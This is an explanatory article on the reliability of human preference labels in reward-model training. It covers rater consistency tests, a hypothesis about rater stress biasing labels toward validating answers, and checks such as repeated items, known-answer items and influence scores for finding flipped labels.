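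The two explanations predict different scores. Random answers would pull scores towards the middle of the scale, lowering them for harmful requests and raising them for harmless ones. A lenient view would lower scores for both, or at least not raise them for harmless requests. The paper reports only overall averages, which can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether race, gender, age, education, income, politics or religion predicted the ratio, and found that they explained little or none of it. So the filter probably doesn't remove one demographic group more than others, though it removes many of the people who judge requests less harshly.

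A better test would use repeated items to identify unstable raters, remove the worst of them, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of equally lenient raters. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting raters in this way produces a better reward model.

### What unstable answers can still show

Ghafouri and colleagues don't want developers to discard every answer that changes. They consider it defensible to train on a weak preference, such as when a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. The variation shows how she weighs competing considerations.

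They make exceptions for non-attitudes, where the rater has no preference for the variation to reveal, and for answers that vary with features a model shouldn't learn from, such as the wording or the order of the options. They would exclude the answers or revise the question when raters fail every consistency test. If raters pass only some of the tests, a developer could give their answers less weight.

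Developers could add a term for each rater's reliability to the Bradley-Terry formula instead of using four categories. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but they object that a single measure of noise treats an answer with no information like an answer that is informative only for one wording of the question.

Telling a weak preference from none takes a lot of data. A rater with a steady 75% preference will repeat her choice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while one who picks at random will repeat hers 50% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. With 20 items, the observed repeat rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, nearly as much as the 12.5-point difference between these two raters.

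### A hypothesis about stressed raters

Consistency tests look for answers that change, so they could miss a lasting source of bias that affects both of a rater's answers in the same way. The shared stress that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect could be one such source. Their paper proposes an audit, and they say they have no direct evidence that such stress has changed the people who compare chatbot answers, or that any such change has affected a particular model.

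In their account, each rater state, such as rested or distressed, has its own Bradley-Terry scores. The reward model learns from the average over all states:

P(A preferred to B) = the sum over states of (the share of answers given in that state) × (the probability of preferring A in that state)

With only two states, normal and strained, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = p + f × d

Here p is the probability in the normal state, f is the share of answers that people give under strain, and d is the change that strain causes. In one of the paper's examples, raters would normally split evenly, 20% of answers come from strained raters, and strain adds 15 percentage points to A's share of those answers. A's overall share rises from 50% to 53%, which gives A a score advantage of 0.12.

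That is small, but training can magnify it. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak (β = 0.1 in direct preference optimisation), a score advantage of 0.12 multiplies the policy's odds of writing A instead of B by about 3.3. The values of f and d are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Because the 3-point shift is an error in one direction, it doesn't average out, even if raters work independently. Shared working conditions also make the data less informative than they look. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. A developer who treats them as 1,000 independent raters will be far too confident in the result.

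Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also predict the direction of the shift. They expect strained raters to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, offer unconditional validation and delay practical advice. They make five predictions:

1. The longer raters have been exposed to the content they judge, the more they prefer such answers.
2. Models trained on their choices write this way mostly in response to trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all in response to neutral questions.
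3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on distressing prompts.
4. When users are in distress, affected models offer more validation relative to advice and referrals.
5. When a prompt falls between a safety refusal and a request for support, affected models lean towards support.

Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The others concern finished models, which might behave as predicted for other reasons, such as a company wanting its chatbot to be warm. The hypothesis would be weaker if researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and instructions and found that raters' preferences stayed stable over time.

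The proposed pilot study can't test how stress affects human raters. It would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, but GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used to train it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the pilot as a test of whether they can measure the predicted writing style reliably.

### Checks that data collectors can run

A company that collects its own comparisons can build checks into the work. The five below detect different problems.

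| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Random or wavering answers | A shortcut that the rater always uses |
| Known-answer items | Inattention or confusion on clear cases | Guessing on close comparisons |
| Timestamps | Rushing, long sessions and sudden changes | The cause of a change |
| Incentives | Nothing directly, but they can encourage care | Any fault that the bonus doesn't measure |
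| Influence scores | Labels that conflict with trusted examples | Errors that the trusted examples share |

Repeating items is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't remember their answers. At 50 cents per judgement, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements costs $250.

Liu and colleagues compare this method with having an expert check a rater's work. Because careful people often disagree about close pairs, an expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater to judge her level of care reliably on three of the four datasets they studied. Repeated items avoid this problem because they compare the rater with herself. In Liu and colleagues' model, the chance that she gives the same answer twice is

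1/2 + c × (1 - w)/2

where c is the share of comparisons she judges carefully and w measures how much she wavers even when careful. Someone who is careful 80% of the time and never wavers will repeat 90% of her answers. So will someone who is always careful but has a w of 0.2. The check can't tell these two raters apart, although the first needs to concentrate and the second may only have weak preferences.

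Liu and colleagues expect careful raters to waver little. That may be optimistic, since people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices. If they were all fully careful, w would be 0.64. The model also doesn't cover raters who always pick the longer answer. They would repeat every choice and get a perfect score.

Known-answer items can expose that rater if the correct answer is the shorter one. They also catch random guessing. A rater who guesses on 20% of comparisons will get about 10% of two-option items wrong, so she has a 12% chance of answering 20 of them correctly in a row. But preference questions rarely have a right answer, so these items have to be clear cases, such as a pair in which one reply only repeats the user's words. A rater who reads the easy pairs and guesses on the hard ones will pass. Debatable items would favour raters who agree with the staff,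 as Meta's entry tests did.

A company can use timestamps to estimate how long raters worked and when they took breaks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden changes in raters' choices and comparing the dates with those of new instructions or model versions. They also suggest using the share of recent prompts that were distressing as a rough measure of exposure. These records can show when choices changed, but not why. Unusually fast answers are worth reviewing, but raters also get faster with experience.

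Incentives are meant to prevent carelessness rather than detect it. Liu and colleagues used a theoretical model of bonuses based on checks like these to calculate how much a company loses because it can't observe quality directly. If the bonus rises steadily with measured quality, checking four times as many labels cuts this loss to about a quarter. With a single bonus for passing a threshold, the loss falls only to about half. The bonus can only reward what the check measures, so if a company pays for self-consistency, raters can easily earn the money by always choosing the longer answer.

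Influence scores can find suspect labels after collection. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a reward model's errors on a small set of trusted comparisons would change if one training label counted slightly more. A label is suspect if giving it more weight would increase those errors.

To test the method, the researchers took 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons and reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers. In random pairs of one reversed and one untouched label, the reversed one had the more suspicious score about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods. The figure was 71% for labels reversed to favour sycophantic answers.

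They also applied the method to Anthropic's original labels and had people review the 100 most suspicious ones, along with 100 chosen at random.

| Reviewers' verdict | Most suspicious 100 | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 47 | 13 |
| Correct label | 38 | 69 |
| Tie | 15 | 18 |

The method therefore makes human review much more efficient, but deleting every suspicious label would also have removed 38 correct ones. If 13% of 15,000 labels are wrong, reviewing the top 100 finds only about 2% of the 1,950 errors.

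Min and colleagues also report that reversing suspicious labels made the reward model more accurate on the trusted comparisons. This is weak evidence of a general improvement, because they used the same comparisons to decide which labels were suspicious.

The choice of trusted comparisons largely determines what counts as an error. To find raters' bias towards longer answers, Min and colleagues used comparisons in which the better answer was also concise. A rater who chose a longer answer because it was more thorough could therefore look biased. The trusted comparisons also have to resemble the data under review. When the researchers took them from a different dataset, the method's success rate fell from 80% to 62%, little better than the other methods.
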